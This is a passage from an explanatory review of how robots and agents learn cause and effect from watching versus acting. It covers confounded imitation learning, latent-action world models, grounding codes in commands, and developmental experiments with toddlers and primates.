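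The condition can also require a learner to ignore something it can see. In another version of the motorway example, the drone also records whether a car on the left brakes. That car responds to the hidden tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. The demonstrator's choice didn't depend on the weather, but the choice of a policy that uses the left-hand car's braking does. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each policy's outcomes were from the demonstrator's, with 0 meaning identical. The policy that left out the left-hand car scored 0.0018, and the one that used everything scored 0.2937.

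Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to longer tasks. A four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that the learner can't sense. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, whereas the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The causal methods leave the compass out. These are success rates in two of the mazes:

| | Medium maze | Large maze |
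|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 88% | 56% |
| Behavioural cloning, all inputs | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning, no compass | 78% | 40% |
| Best method that omits the compass | 91% | 59% |

When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, learners that practised with the compass scored about as well as those without it. Learners with the compass failed only when the wind changed, so testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The method depends on somebody supplying a correct causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because the robot's direction is hidden and influences the demonstrator, but leaving out the compass still clearly helped.

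### Inferring the hidden factor

When no suitable set of observations exists, a learner may be able to work out the hidden factor as it goes. Vuorio and colleagues' method has three parts:

1. The learner explores the environment without knowing θ. Its actions then carry no information about θ, so a model trained on this experience has to infer θ from how the environment responds.
2. The model estimates θ for each of the demonstrator's recordings, and behavioural cloning trains a policy that takes the estimate as an input.
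3. In a new situation, the learner alternates between acting and updating its estimate.

On the slot machine, the method learned the corrected policy almost exactly, while ordinary cloning with a memory reproduced the self-deluded one. Vuorio and colleagues also tested three control tasks: landing a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, running at a target speed, and running to a target position. Only the demonstrator knew whether the controls were swapped or what the exact target was. The method clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, without asking the demonstrator anything. GAIL beat ordinary cloning only on the landing task.

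They also prove that recordings alone can be enough if θ stays fixed throughout each recording and the demonstrator keeps trying every action in every state. On the slot machine, θ stays fixed and she pulls even the bad levers now and then, so a learner can compare the levers within one very long recording and work out how often each pays in that game. This doesn't contradict the 2021 report, which didn't assume these conditions. The box game doesn't meet the second condition because the demonstrator never opens the wrong box. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed θ may be unrealistic for driving, where conditions change from one stretch of road to the next.

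### What changes without action labels

These imitation methods all use recorded actions, but most of the problems they address remain when the actions are not recorded. A latent-action model trained on video of the box game could learn a perfect code for "open left" and another for "open right". Its forward model would still predict a prize after either code, because no recording shows a frog.

A policy trained on inferred labels or latent actions can learn to repeat the previous action, or to brake when the dashboard light is on, just as one trained on true labels can.

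These remedies are harder to apply when the actions are not recorded. Shao and colleagues' method needs the recorded actions as its targets, Zhang and colleagues' condition assumes that the learner knows P(x | Z), and Vuorio and colleagues' method estimates θ from actions together with their results. In the landing task, a recording that includes the demonstrator's commands shows whether the controls are swapped, because it shows which engine the "left" command fires. Video alone shows only which engine fired, so a "left" command with normal controls looks the same as a "right" command with swapped ones. The learner would have to fire an engine itself to find out which controls it has.

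## Connecting observed changes to the agent's own actions

A learner that watched enough video of a claw machine could identify everything the claw does: move left, move right, drop, rise and close. It still couldn't play if given five unmarked buttons, because the video never showed which button produces which change. Learning what each button does is an example of grounding, which connects the changes a learner has observed to commands it can execute.

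Pressing four of the claw machine's buttons once each would be enough to match each button to the change it causes. A robot arm takes more work because its commands vary continuously, the same command has different effects in different positions, and the video may show a human instead of a robot.

### Motor babbling

Babies make random grasping movements before they can reach accurately, and a robot can learn about its body in a similar way. In motor babbling, the robot sends random commands, each lasting a short time, and records what happens. In 1991, Michael Kuperstein described a robot that moved a stick to random positions in front of two cameras, while a neural network learned which joint angles matched each view of the stick. BCO's random practice is also motor babbling.

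Random commands have a further advantage, which is that they are unrelated to any hidden reason for acting. Take the people who use hot water only on stubborn jars, and suppose that half of all jars are stubborn. These success rates are invented:

| | Opens without hot water | Opens with hot water |
|---|---|---|
| Loose jars | 90% | 100% |
| Stubborn jars | 20% | 60% |
| What a viewer of those people sees | 90% | 60% |
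| What a robot finds if it flips a coin for each jar | 55% | 80% |

Hot water helps with both kinds of jar, but a viewer who can't tell them apart would conclude that it does harm. The robot can't tell them apart either. Its coin comes up heads equally often for both kinds, so each of its two averages covers the same mix of jars. In the notation of the box game, the coin makes R(x, θ) equal to 1 for every value of the hidden factor θ, so

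p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, do(a))

Random commands also help a learner distinguish the effects of its actions from exogenous changes. If it presses the claw machine's buttons at random, trams pass the window as often after one button as after another. Over many presses, the effect of the trams averages out, and any remaining difference between what the learner sees after each button is due to the buttons.

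A robot doesn't have to choose its commands at random. If it chooses them using only information it has recorded, it can take that information into account later. But a sensible rule would skip many commands that random choice eventually tries. However, an arm moving at random spends most of its time in empty air, so it learns a lot about its joints and very little about lids.

### From codes to commands

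Latent actions can reduce the number of labels that grounding requires. LAPO, LAPA and CLAM use labelled examples to train a decoder from codes to commands, while ILPO matches its codes to the results of actions the agent tries itself. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* points out that the policy that chooses the codes can either stay fixed while a decoder trains or keep training with it.

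In *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), a robot policy with 10% of the labelled demonstrations succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary policy with the same labels. The ordinary policy needed all the demonstrations to reach 54.2%. With the labels fixed at 10%, adding more action-free video accounted for 13.9 points of the gain.

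Like any inverse model, a decoder tends to output the commands that were common in its training data. If a red button and a blue button both move the claw left, but the player in the labelled data only pressed red, the decoder will always output red. This works unless the red button breaks, in which case the decoder will still output red even though blue would move the claw.

### From commands to codes

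A controller works in the other direction, taking a command and outputting the code for the change the command should produce. It learns p(z | s, a), the probability of code z given state s and command a, which doesn't depend on how often the labelled player used each command. But the controller can still be wrong about what a button does if the player had hidden reasons for pressing it.

A controller for a keyboard can be little more than a list of codes, one for each key. *OnlyAct* (2026) starts with the average code of the labelled clips for each key. For continuous commands, it uses a small network instead.

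Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tried this with a world model trained on ordinary YouTube videos. The dancers, cars and guitar-playing hands in these videos have no body in common, so the codes came to describe movement at a place in the picture. When they applied the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. In a scene with two people, only the person closest to the man's original position started to walk.

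The controller learned from labelled recordings of a robot arm. It needed a camera image as well as the command because the codes represent movement relative to the camera's view. If one camera faces the arm and another is behind it, the same command moves the arm left in one picture and right in the other. A controller that received only the command learned to output a code for no movement, probably because the different directions averaged out.

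To plan a movement, the learner generates 300 sequences of three commands. The controller translates them, and the world model predicts the result of each sequence. The learner keeps the ten sequences whose predicted results are closest to a goal image, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats this 15 times.

The best version's plans missed the recorded movement by 10 centimetres. Two world models that had used action labels from the start missed by 15 and 5 centimetres. When Garrido and colleagues' model learned its codes from the robot's own videos, still without labels, the error fell to about 6 centimetres. These are good results for codes learned without labels, but the test compared plans with recordings that covered less than a second of motion. No robot carried out the plans, and the task was only to move the arm to a position.

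### Adding actions after watching

A world model can also learn from video alone, without latent actions, and gain the robot's actions as an input in later training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their features. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network on under 62 hours of recordings from one type of robot arm. This network takes the current features, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the next features. It is the model that missed by 15 centimetres in Garrido and colleagues' comparison.

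The paper describes the 62 hours as unlabelled only because they had no labels for the task or for success. Every frame included the gripper's position, angle and opening, and the model treats the change in these values between frames as the action. This records what the arm did, which can differ from the command it received. If a wall blocked the gripper, the command would be "forward" but the recorded action would be close to zero.

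Assran and colleagues tested the model in two labs that didn't appear in its robot data. They gave it images of the goal and, for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, images of the intermediate steps. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by behavioural cloning on a large collection of robot data and then on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
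|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The learned effects of actions carried over to new rooms and objects, at least for the same type of arm, but not to every camera position. If the robot's base is out of view, the picture may not show which way is "forward". Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

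*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) measured how many action labels this kind of training needs. Its model, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, with recorded key presses and mouse movements for only some of those hours. A learned placeholder replaced the missing actions. The table shows how closely the model's predictions matched held-out video when it received the players' actions. A model trained with no actions scores 0%, and one trained with all of them scores 100%.

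| Hours with recorded actions | PSNR | SSIM (structural similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

In another test, the model had action labels only for the Overworld, Minecraft's main setting, but was also trained on unlabelled video of two very different settings, the Nether and the End. In those two settings, it reached 76% of the full model's score on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. The unlabelled video mattered, because a model trained without any video of the Nether predicted it poorly. The result is encouraging for learning from web video, but Minecraft's controls work the same way in all three settings, which may not be true across different robots and kitchens. The test also used actions that players chose, so it is weaker evidence about actions they would rarely take.

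Studies differ on how much it helps to pretrain on plain video prediction before training with actions. *DreamDojo* (2026) found only a marginal benefit for a model of a humanoid robot, while pretraining with latent actions came much closer to the results with true action labels. *XPACE* (2026) found that pretraining on video alone improved later learning when the action training was kept the same. Both findings could be right, because *DreamDojo* compared ways of training a world model, while *XPACE* measured how well a policy predicted recorded actions.

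### CLAP: starting with the robot's commands

The methods above learn about changes first and connect them to commands later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, reverse the order, so that every code has a command behind it from the beginning:

1. A network compresses short sequences of robot arm commands into 16 codes each, drawn from a list of 256. A decoder learns to turn the codes back into commands.
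2. An inverse model learns to infer the same codes from video. For robot video, training pulls its output towards the code for the true command and away from the codes of other clips. For human video, which has no commands, the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the inverse model. A separate list of codes absorbs changes in the background.
3. A vision-language model learns to predict codes from an image and an instruction, using both robot and human video.
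4. A final network, trained only on robot data, outputs positions, angles and gripper openings for two arms.

The main training data contained about 1,900 hours of robot recordings and only 90 hours of human video. For two tests with unfamiliar objects, Zhang and colleagues filmed extra videos of people doing the tasks. The results show what the robot gained from them:

| | Without the human videos | With them |
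|---|---|---|
| Success, making bouquets | 10% | 45% |
| Success, picking up and placing objects | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong object, bouquets (of 20 attempts) | 8 | 0 |
| Failed grasp, bouquets | 3 | 2 |
| Failed placement, bouquets | 7 | 9 |

Almost all the improvement came from choosing the right flowers. The robot handled them no better, and placement failures rose slightly, perhaps because more attempts reached that stage. The videos also suited the robot unusually well, because the person wore a camera near the height of the robot's camera and opened and closed a hand like a gripper.

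### Which labels are worth most

Demonstrations are good data for training a policy because they show the task done well. They are less useful for learning what actions do, because they cover few actions and the demonstrator had reasons for choosing them. A robot following random commands avoids both problems but seldom touches anything. Play is a compromise in which a person or robot handles objects without a set task.

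In *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot played by itself. A language model suggested simple interactions, such as closing a drawer. Other software brought the gripper into contact with the object, and a policy learned from human video carried out the rest of the movement. The robot made about 400 attempts in three hours, and 73% succeeded. The failures are useful too, because videos of people contain few of the mistakes a robot makes.

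There is good evidence that a wider range of actions helps. In the IRIS experiments, pretraining on random movements greatly improved an inverse model in new layouts. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in those layouts whether the model followed recorded frames or predicted ones. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained world models either on demonstrations alone or on a mix that added altered demonstrations, other policies' attempts and a broad range of valid movements. With the same number of training updates, the mix reduced errors by 19% to 48% in five models.

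Once the data cover the relevant actions, more examples of those actions add little. On a claw machine whose buttons always work, a learner who presses the left button a thousand times learns no more than from pressing it once, and learns nothing about the right button. *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) compared 10, 100, 500 and 3,000 hours of human data. Up to 500 hours, the larger datasets added new kinds of movement. The increase to 3,000 hours mostly added examples of existing kinds, and the robot's success didn't improve. The training method may partly explain the lack of improvement, because it treats the video of one clip and the action of another as a mismatch even when both clips show the same movement.

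The same applies to viewpoints. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) found that a small dataset filmed with two cameras helped more than pretraining on about a hundred times as much footage from one camera. Depth is ambiguous from a single viewpoint, so a short movement towards the camera may look the same as a longer one.

Training a world model only on successful clips can also bias its predictions. If Dreamer 4 learned only from clips in which players found iron, it might predict that digging anywhere would reveal iron. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained its policy on clips that completed a task, but trained its world model on an unselected sample. They also hid the current task from the world model, which could otherwise have predicted what usually happens during that task, whatever action the player took.

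### When the bodies differ

A person opening a jar uses five fingers, a flexible wrist and skin that grips. Many robots have two rigid fingers. A robot learning by watching has to work out which of its commands would produce a similar movement, and whether that movement would have the same effect. Even if its gripper follows the person's wrist exactly, it may slide round the lid without turning it.

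A common approach is to describe both bodies using only features they share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe each hand by the position and angle of the wrist and a number from 0 to 1 for how closed the hand is. This works for pushing a drawer shut, but it leaves out force and what the individual fingers do.

Software also has to estimate the wrist's position in most ordinary video. In the bouquet task, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried treating the palm as the gripper and the gap between thumb and forefinger as its opening. Errors in the estimated positions made the robot fail more often. For its comparison with true labels, *DreamDojo* avoided such errors by recording people with motion-capture gloves and converting their movements to the humanoid's joints, but web video lacks these glove recordings.

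Each body can also have its own action encoder, a network that translates its commands into a shared form. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) describes this as common practice and uses it as the baseline for a single latent-action interface. Separate encoders can handle very different commands, but each needs labelled data from its own body. With any of these methods, the robot still has to find out which effects it can produce, since its gripper may be too weak to turn a tight lid, for example.

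### What a measure of success adds

Grounding lets a robot predict what its commands will do. To improve on the demonstrator, it also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Dreamer 4 learned a reward from records of when players obtained useful items. It then practised inside its own world model, without playing the real game, and made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for the strongest alternative policy, which copied players' actions. Dreamer 4 also found diamonds in 0.7% of games, making it the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings.

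Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to real robots. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, uses three models pretrained on about a million samples of human video: a policy, a forward dynamics model and a value model, which estimates how close a state is to success. The value model learns from

V_t = γ^(T−t) r

where T is the final time step, r is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a state 50 steps before success would have a value of 0.61, and one 10 steps before it would have 0.90.

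The robot's three hours of play adapted the forward and value models to its body, and 25 demonstrations of each task, given by remote control, adapted the policy. The robot then made 20 attempts at the task. For moments in its failed attempts, the method looked for a better action:

1. It finds a moment from a successful attempt with a similar value and a similar appearance.
2. The policy proposes several actions that suit the current scene but lean towards what worked in the successful attempt.
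3. The forward model predicts the result of each action.
4. The value model ranks the predicted results, and the best action replaces the original one in the training data.

After retraining, the robot made another 20 attempts and repeated the process. Across seven tasks on two types of robot, average success rose from 40% to 81%. Nobody showed the robot how to correct its mistakes, but people reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

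Chen and colleagues also tested the rankings on the robot. They returned it to 30 failed states and tried a high-ranked, a middle-ranked and a low-ranked correction from each. The robot recovered 19 times with the high-ranked correction, 10 times with the middle-ranked one and once with the low-ranked one. Because each comparison started from the same state and changed only the action, this is direct evidence that the models could predict which actions would work better.

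### What came from watching and what from acting

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested it on the five tasks they gave one of the robots. Each figure comes from 75 trials.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, from human video and demonstrations | 41.3% |
| Full method without human video | 52.0% |
| Two rounds of attempts, without corrected actions | 62.7% |
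| Full method without the three hours of play | 65.3% |
| Full method | 85.3% |

Removing human video lowered the score by 33 points, and removing play lowered it by 20, which shows that the robot needed both. These losses aren't shares of the total improvement, because each comparison kept the other part in place.

Watching human video contributed to both the starting policy and the models that judged alternatives. When the policy, forward model and value model all learned from robot recordings instead, 61.3% of trials succeeded. Using human video for only the forward and value models raised success to 69.3%, a difference of six trials. Using it for the policy as well raised success to 85.3%, so much of the benefit of watching came from better proposals from the policy. Human video covered more everyday objects and rooms than the robot data, but it also differed in viewpoint and tasks, so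 the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

By acting, the robot produced failures, observed the results of its movements and found the successes that guided its corrections. Even the version without play kept updating its forward model during the task, so none of these results relied on watching alone to predict what the robot's actions would do.

The method produced corrections more often after small mistakes. When the gripper was within about 3 centimetres of a successful path, 55% of the moments after the mistake produced a correction that the robot trained on. The figure was 24% for larger mistakes that the robot could still have recovered from, because the method needs a similar moment from a successful attempt to produce a correction, and fewer of these moments had one.

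## Using an observed cause in a way nobody demonstrated

The robots that learned from their failures were improving on tasks that people had demonstrated. A harder test is whether a learner that has only seen B follow A can find its own way to cause A in order to get B. The learner can't pass this test by copying, because nobody has performed an action to copy.

*Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) gives the example of a broom that slips down a wall and hits a light switch, and the light comes on. A person who sees this has learned how to turn on the light, and will use a finger instead of a broom.

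In 1997 the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call described a similar case, in which an ape sees the wind shake a branch until fruit falls. They thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch itself. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, knew of no study in which an animal had spontaneously invented a suitable action after only watching one event predict another.

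### Three views of causation

Both examples rely on the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if an intervention that changes X would also change Y. It makes no difference whether a hand, a broom or the wind does the intervening, as long as it comes from outside the system. Lansdell summarises three views of causes that the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes:

| View | What the learner can learn from | How it could learn about the light switch |
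|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Its own actions | It bumps into the switch and the light comes on |
| Agent-centred | Its own actions and other agents' | It sees somebody press the switch |
| Interventionist | Anything that changes the switch | It sees the broom fall |

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the egocentric view, and imitation needs only the agent-centred one. Woodward argues that only humans have the interventionist view. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik (2024) similarly divide causal understanding into first-personal, third-personal and impersonal. They say fully impersonal reasoning develops after age four, but also cite experiments suggesting that rats can learn a causal structure by watching and then act on it.

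### Combining watching with practice

Suppose a robot has learned through motor babbling that a nudge of its elbow flips a switch 80% of the time. From watching objects fall against a particular switch, it has also learned that the light comes on 95% of the time when something flips the switch, and never otherwise. If a is the nudge, x is whether the switch flips and y is whether the light comes on, then

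p(y | do(a)) = Σₓ p(y | do(x)) p(x | do(a))

The robot's nudge should therefore turn on the light 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the time, although nobody has ever shown the robot an elbow turning on a light. It learned one of these two probabilities from practice and the other from watching.

The calculation requires the elbow to affect the light only through the switch. This condition fails if the nudge also knocks over the lamp. Whatever flipped the switch in the recordings must also have had no other connection with the light. A falling broom meets this second condition well, but the wind in Tomasello and Call's example doesn't, because it blows on the fruit as well as on the branch. If the fruit fell only because the wind hit it directly, an ape that shook the branch on a still day would get no fruit.

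### Three lights

Lansdell's first experiment used two systems that look the same to an observer. Each can be pictured as three lights. Light 1 comes on at random in 10% of time steps, light 2 follows one step later, and light 3 follows one step after that. In the first system, a chain, light 2 triggers light 3. In the second, a delayed fork, light 1 triggers both of the others, with a longer delay for light 3. Writing L₁(t) for the state of light 1 at time t, and similarly for the others:

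Both systems: L₂(t) = L₁(t − 1)

Chain: L₃(t) = L₂(t − 1)

Fork: L₃(t) = L₁(t − 2)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the third, so the two systems produce identical recordings. (In the simulation, lights 2 and 3 also came on by themselves in 1% of steps, which occasionally gave a clue.)

An outside disturbance distinguishes the chain from the fork. If it switches on light 2 while light 1 has stayed off, light 3 is certain to follow in the chain, but in the fork it follows only by coincidence, about 11% of the time if light 3 has its own disturbances in 10% of steps.

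An agent watched a short sequence and earned a reward if it named the right system. In a harder version, the lights were blurred spots in an image. The table shows how much training that version took.

| What the agent received | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The lights alone | Never learned |
| The lights, with unmarked disturbances | About 50,000 |
| The lights, with a signal marking each disturbance | A few thousand |
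| Control over the disturbances | A few thousand |

An agent that watched marked disturbances needed roughly as much training as one that caused them. The main advantage of acting here was knowing when and where an intervention had happened, which a marker could also indicate.

### The escape room

In the lights experiment, the agent's actions already intervened on the right variables. A robot has no command for "switch on light 2", so it has to find out which of its movements would turn the light on. Lansdell's second experiment added this problem.

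The agent is in a room laid out as a five-by-five grid, with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. One button, chosen at random for each trial, opens the door for five steps. For the first 20 steps, the agent can only watch a white object bounce at random between the buttons, and the display turns red when the object reaches the working button. A green signal then appears, and the agent has ten steps to steer a different, grey object to the working button and out through the door. Ten steps aren't enough to try all three buttons, so the agent has to use what it saw.

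After about 200,000 trials, the agent reached the right button and then the door in a high proportion of trials. It wasn't copying the white object's path, because that object moved at random and could move diagonally, which the agent couldn't.

The agent received ten points for reaching the open door and nothing for watching. Because the working button changed from trial to trial, this reward taught the agent to notice which button worked for the white object and to take the grey object there. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises many versions of a task until it can work out a new version quickly. An imitator trained in the same room without a reward would have learned to bounce between the buttons.

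The test was also narrow. The room, the buttons and the red signal were the same in every trial, so the agent could have succeeded with the rule "go where it turned red, then go to the door." It also had plenty of practice pressing all three buttons over 200,000 trials. The result shows that an agent can learn to act on an event it has only watched, but not that it would know what to do with an unfamiliar lever. Lansdell notes that the experiment didn't test whether the agent could divide a scene into objects and learn how to manipulate each one.

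### Agents that observe and agents that intervene

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested agents on causal structures the agents had never encountered. Each structure had five quantities, one of them hidden, and each possible link between them was positive, negative or absent, which allows 59,049 structures. The researchers kept 408 for testing, including 12 chosen at random and every relabelled version of those 12.

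In each episode, the agent had four steps to gather information. An outside intervention then set one visible quantity to −5, and the agent had to pick the visible quantity that would be highest as a result. Its reward was the value of the quantity it picked.

One agent could only observe. At each step it named a quantity and saw a case where that quantity happened to equal 5. Another agent could intervene by setting the quantity to 5 itself. This is the difference between seeing a barometer's needle fall and pushing it down.

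Dasgupta and colleagues compared the observing agent with an ideal player that knew every correlation perfectly but nothing about causes. This player would treat the −5 as evidence about whatever normally influences that quantity, even though something outside had set it. The observing agent earned more than this player. Its advantage appeared only when the quantity that had been set had causes of its own, because only then does seeing a value support different conclusions from setting it.

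The intervening agent did only marginally better than the observing agent overall (p = 0.06). It did clearly better when the hidden quantity influenced both the quantity that was set and others, because then observation alone can't separate the causal effect from the hidden influence. Both agents also did better when they chose which quantities to examine than when the choice was random.

The observing agent, however, learned from rewards as well as observation. Every training episode ended with a question about an intervention, and the reward depended on the answer, so the agent got extensive feedback on how observations relate to the results of interventions.

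### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) removed reward and practice from training and asked whether an agent could learn to do science from a textbook of other people's experiments.

Each recording covered a new network of five variables, A to E. The demonstrator set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and saw what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and took the best action. The agent learned by behavioural cloning to predict the demonstrator's actions.

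D never influenced E in the training recordings, even indirectly, but in the test networks the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent set each variable itself, as the demonstrator had, and used the results to raise E. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the best ones more often than those of four simpler rules, including one that repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest E.

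This is compatible with the copying argument. The agent copied a procedure, but the result depended on the network in front of it. No recording showed that D affects E, so the agent learned this from its own experiment. When Lampinen and colleagues let agents watch the network but not intervene, they performed much worse, though still better than with no information.

The agent also needed varied recordings. The main experiment used 1,277 network structures for training. With 428, the agent did worse on new structures, and with 195 it did poorly. In a larger task with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even with combinations it had never seen.

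Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text game. In each round, colour, shape or texture decided which object won a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature mattered. The four worked examples it was given covered only two of the three features. It could solve games that depended on the third only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

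These recordings were much more informative than ordinary video. They included the demonstrator's actions, and the agent's observations listed the previous intervention. The demonstrator also changed every variable to see what would happen. People in cooking videos usually know what works already, so they seldom run experiments like opening one jar with hot water and a similar one without it to compare the results.

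### Emulation and displays without an actor

If a child watches someone open a door with an elbow and then opens it by hand, the child is emulating rather than imitating. Researchers can test for emulation by removing the actor. In a "ghost" display, the apparatus seems to move by itself, often because someone hidden is pulling a fishing line.

The results depend on the species and on what counts as success. After a ghost display of a sliding door, all eight chimpanzees and all eight children in earlier tests opened it at least once, but none of the eight squirrel monkeys did, according to *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*. An animal can open a sliding door by fiddling with it, so matching the direction in which the door moved is better evidence of learning than just opening it. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*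 describes a similar task with a door that could be pushed or pulled. Two-year-olds matched the direction they had seen, while great apes opened the door but didn't match the direction. In that paper's own experiment, macaques did learn from watching a computer make choices when those choices were linked to the monkeys' own reward.

Tests that use ghost displays may underestimate apes' ability to emulate. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* points out that a ghost display has no visible goal and that the ape often watches alone. At the time, only one ape study had found emulation after a ghost display, and only when another chimpanzee was present.

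Animals can also copy too faithfully. Lansdell describes cases of over-imitation in which animals adopt a demonstrator's poor method, while animals that try the task alone find the best method sooner. Human infants are sometimes more selective. Goddu and Gopnik describe an experiment in which an adult turned on a light by touching a box with her head. Fourteen-month-olds copied this, even a week later. But if a blanket had kept the adult from using her hands, infants used their own hands. They seem to have considered why she used her head.

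Rats can distinguish seeing from doing in at least one setting. Bonawitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Aaron Blaisdell and others in which rats learned that a light predicted both a tone and food. The rats expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they produced it themselves by pressing a lever. That is the right response if the light causes both the tone and the food. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. The rats also weren't inventing a new way to get food.

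### Toddlers and a sliding block

Bonawitz and colleagues tested children with a version of the wind-and-fruit example. A block slid along a track, apparently by itself, and touched a base wired to a toy aeroplane, which then lit up and spun. After the children had seen this several times, the researchers gave them the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Children who didn't try within a minute got a hint. The plane stayed off whatever the children did, and the researchers recorded whether they looked at it after moving the block to the base, which would suggest that they expected it to start.

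Nearly all the children had learned the sequence. When the block touched the base and nothing happened, 16 of 18 toddlers (average age two) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (average age nearly four) looked towards the plane. Using the sequence was harder. The table counts only children who moved the block to the base, with or without the hint.

| What the children saw | Expected their own action to work |
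|---|---|
| **Preschoolers** | |
| Block slides by itself | 14 of 16 |
| **Toddlers** | |
| Block slides by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, but the plane starts every time | 1 of 14 |
| A hand appears to push the block | 13 of 16 |
| Block slides by itself, then a hand pushes it once and the plane stays off | 9 of 16 |
| Block slides by itself, with the plane attached directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
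| Block slides by itself, and an adult says "the block can make it go" | 18 of 32 |
| Block slides by itself, and an adult only draws attention to it | 1 of 16 |

The toddlers could predict the plane's behaviour and could move the block, but they didn't connect the two without help. In machine learning terms, they had something like a model of p(s′ | s) and a suitable action, but hadn't inferred that the action would produce the change. *Giving the Giggles* (Muentener, Friel and Schulz, 2012) found the same failure with physical outcomes, but toddlers did act on what they had seen when the outcome was psychological.

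Most rows came from separate experiments without random assignment, so comparisons between them need some caution. The toddlers' doubts also happened to be correct. A hidden assistant was both moving the block and switching on the plane, so the assistant was a confounder and the block had no effect. But preschoolers and adults couldn't know that, and moving the block was the obvious way to find out.

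Toddlers do much better when they see a person produce the effect. Waismeyer and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik in which two-year-olds worked out a causal relation by watching somebody act on an object and produce an effect some distance away. In the 2015 study itself, *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, toddlers watched an adult use two objects that worked only some of the time. Without practicing with the objects first, they chose the one with the higher success rate, even when both had produced the effect the same number of times.

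An earlier experiment, which Bonawitz and colleagues also describe, is closer to the case of the broom and the light switch. Two-year-olds saw that whenever a machine made a sound, an object several feet away lit up. The experimenter then hid the object and made the sound by poking a stick into the machine. When the children got the stick and could see the object again, they poked the machine and looked towards the object. They had never seen the stick followed by the light, so they must have combined two separate observations.

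### Does this depend on having acted before?

One objection is that all of these learners had already learned from acting, so none of them learned about causes by watching alone. By the age of two, a child has pushed, pulled and dropped thousands of things. *Infants' causal learning* (Meltzoff, 2007) describes a tradition, going back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, which holds that infants' own movements are essential to learning and that watching teaches them little.

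Some evidence for this comes from experiments Goddu and Gopnik describe, in which three-month-olds who couldn't yet grasp objects wore Velcro mittens that picked up toys. Afterwards, the infants responded to other people's reaching more like six-month-olds do. In *Shifting goals*, infants who practised using one object to get another understood other people's goals better. Infants who only watched showed no overall benefit, although they had seen more well-executed actions than the first group had performed.

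But *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* suggests that children under two may learn more about what a rake can be used for by watching someone use it than by handling it, though they may need to see demonstrations over several weeks. The block experiment also shows that being able to act isn't enough. The toddlers could all move the block, and when the researchers finally showed them how to start the plane with it, they did so repeatedly.

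The artificial agents can be compared more precisely because their whole history is known. Lansdell's agent had acted in every training trial, so its success fits the objection. Lampinen and colleagues' agent had never acted before its test, which shows that a learner doesn't always need its own practice to acquire a strategy for finding causes. However, the recordings it learned from used the same commands it would use itself. A robot that learns from action-free video lacks that advantage. It could learn from the broom that the switch controls the light, but it would still need practice, or labelled data from a similar body, to find out how to flip the switch.

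## Testing whether a model predicts the effect of an action

A robot that has both watched and practised may have a world model that accepts commands but makes little use of them. Suppose that in every training recording, a person steers a robot arm towards a mug and the arm picks it up. A model that ignored the command and always showed the arm picking up the mug would produce realistic video and match almost every recording held back for testing. But it would still show the arm picking up the mug when the command was to move away.

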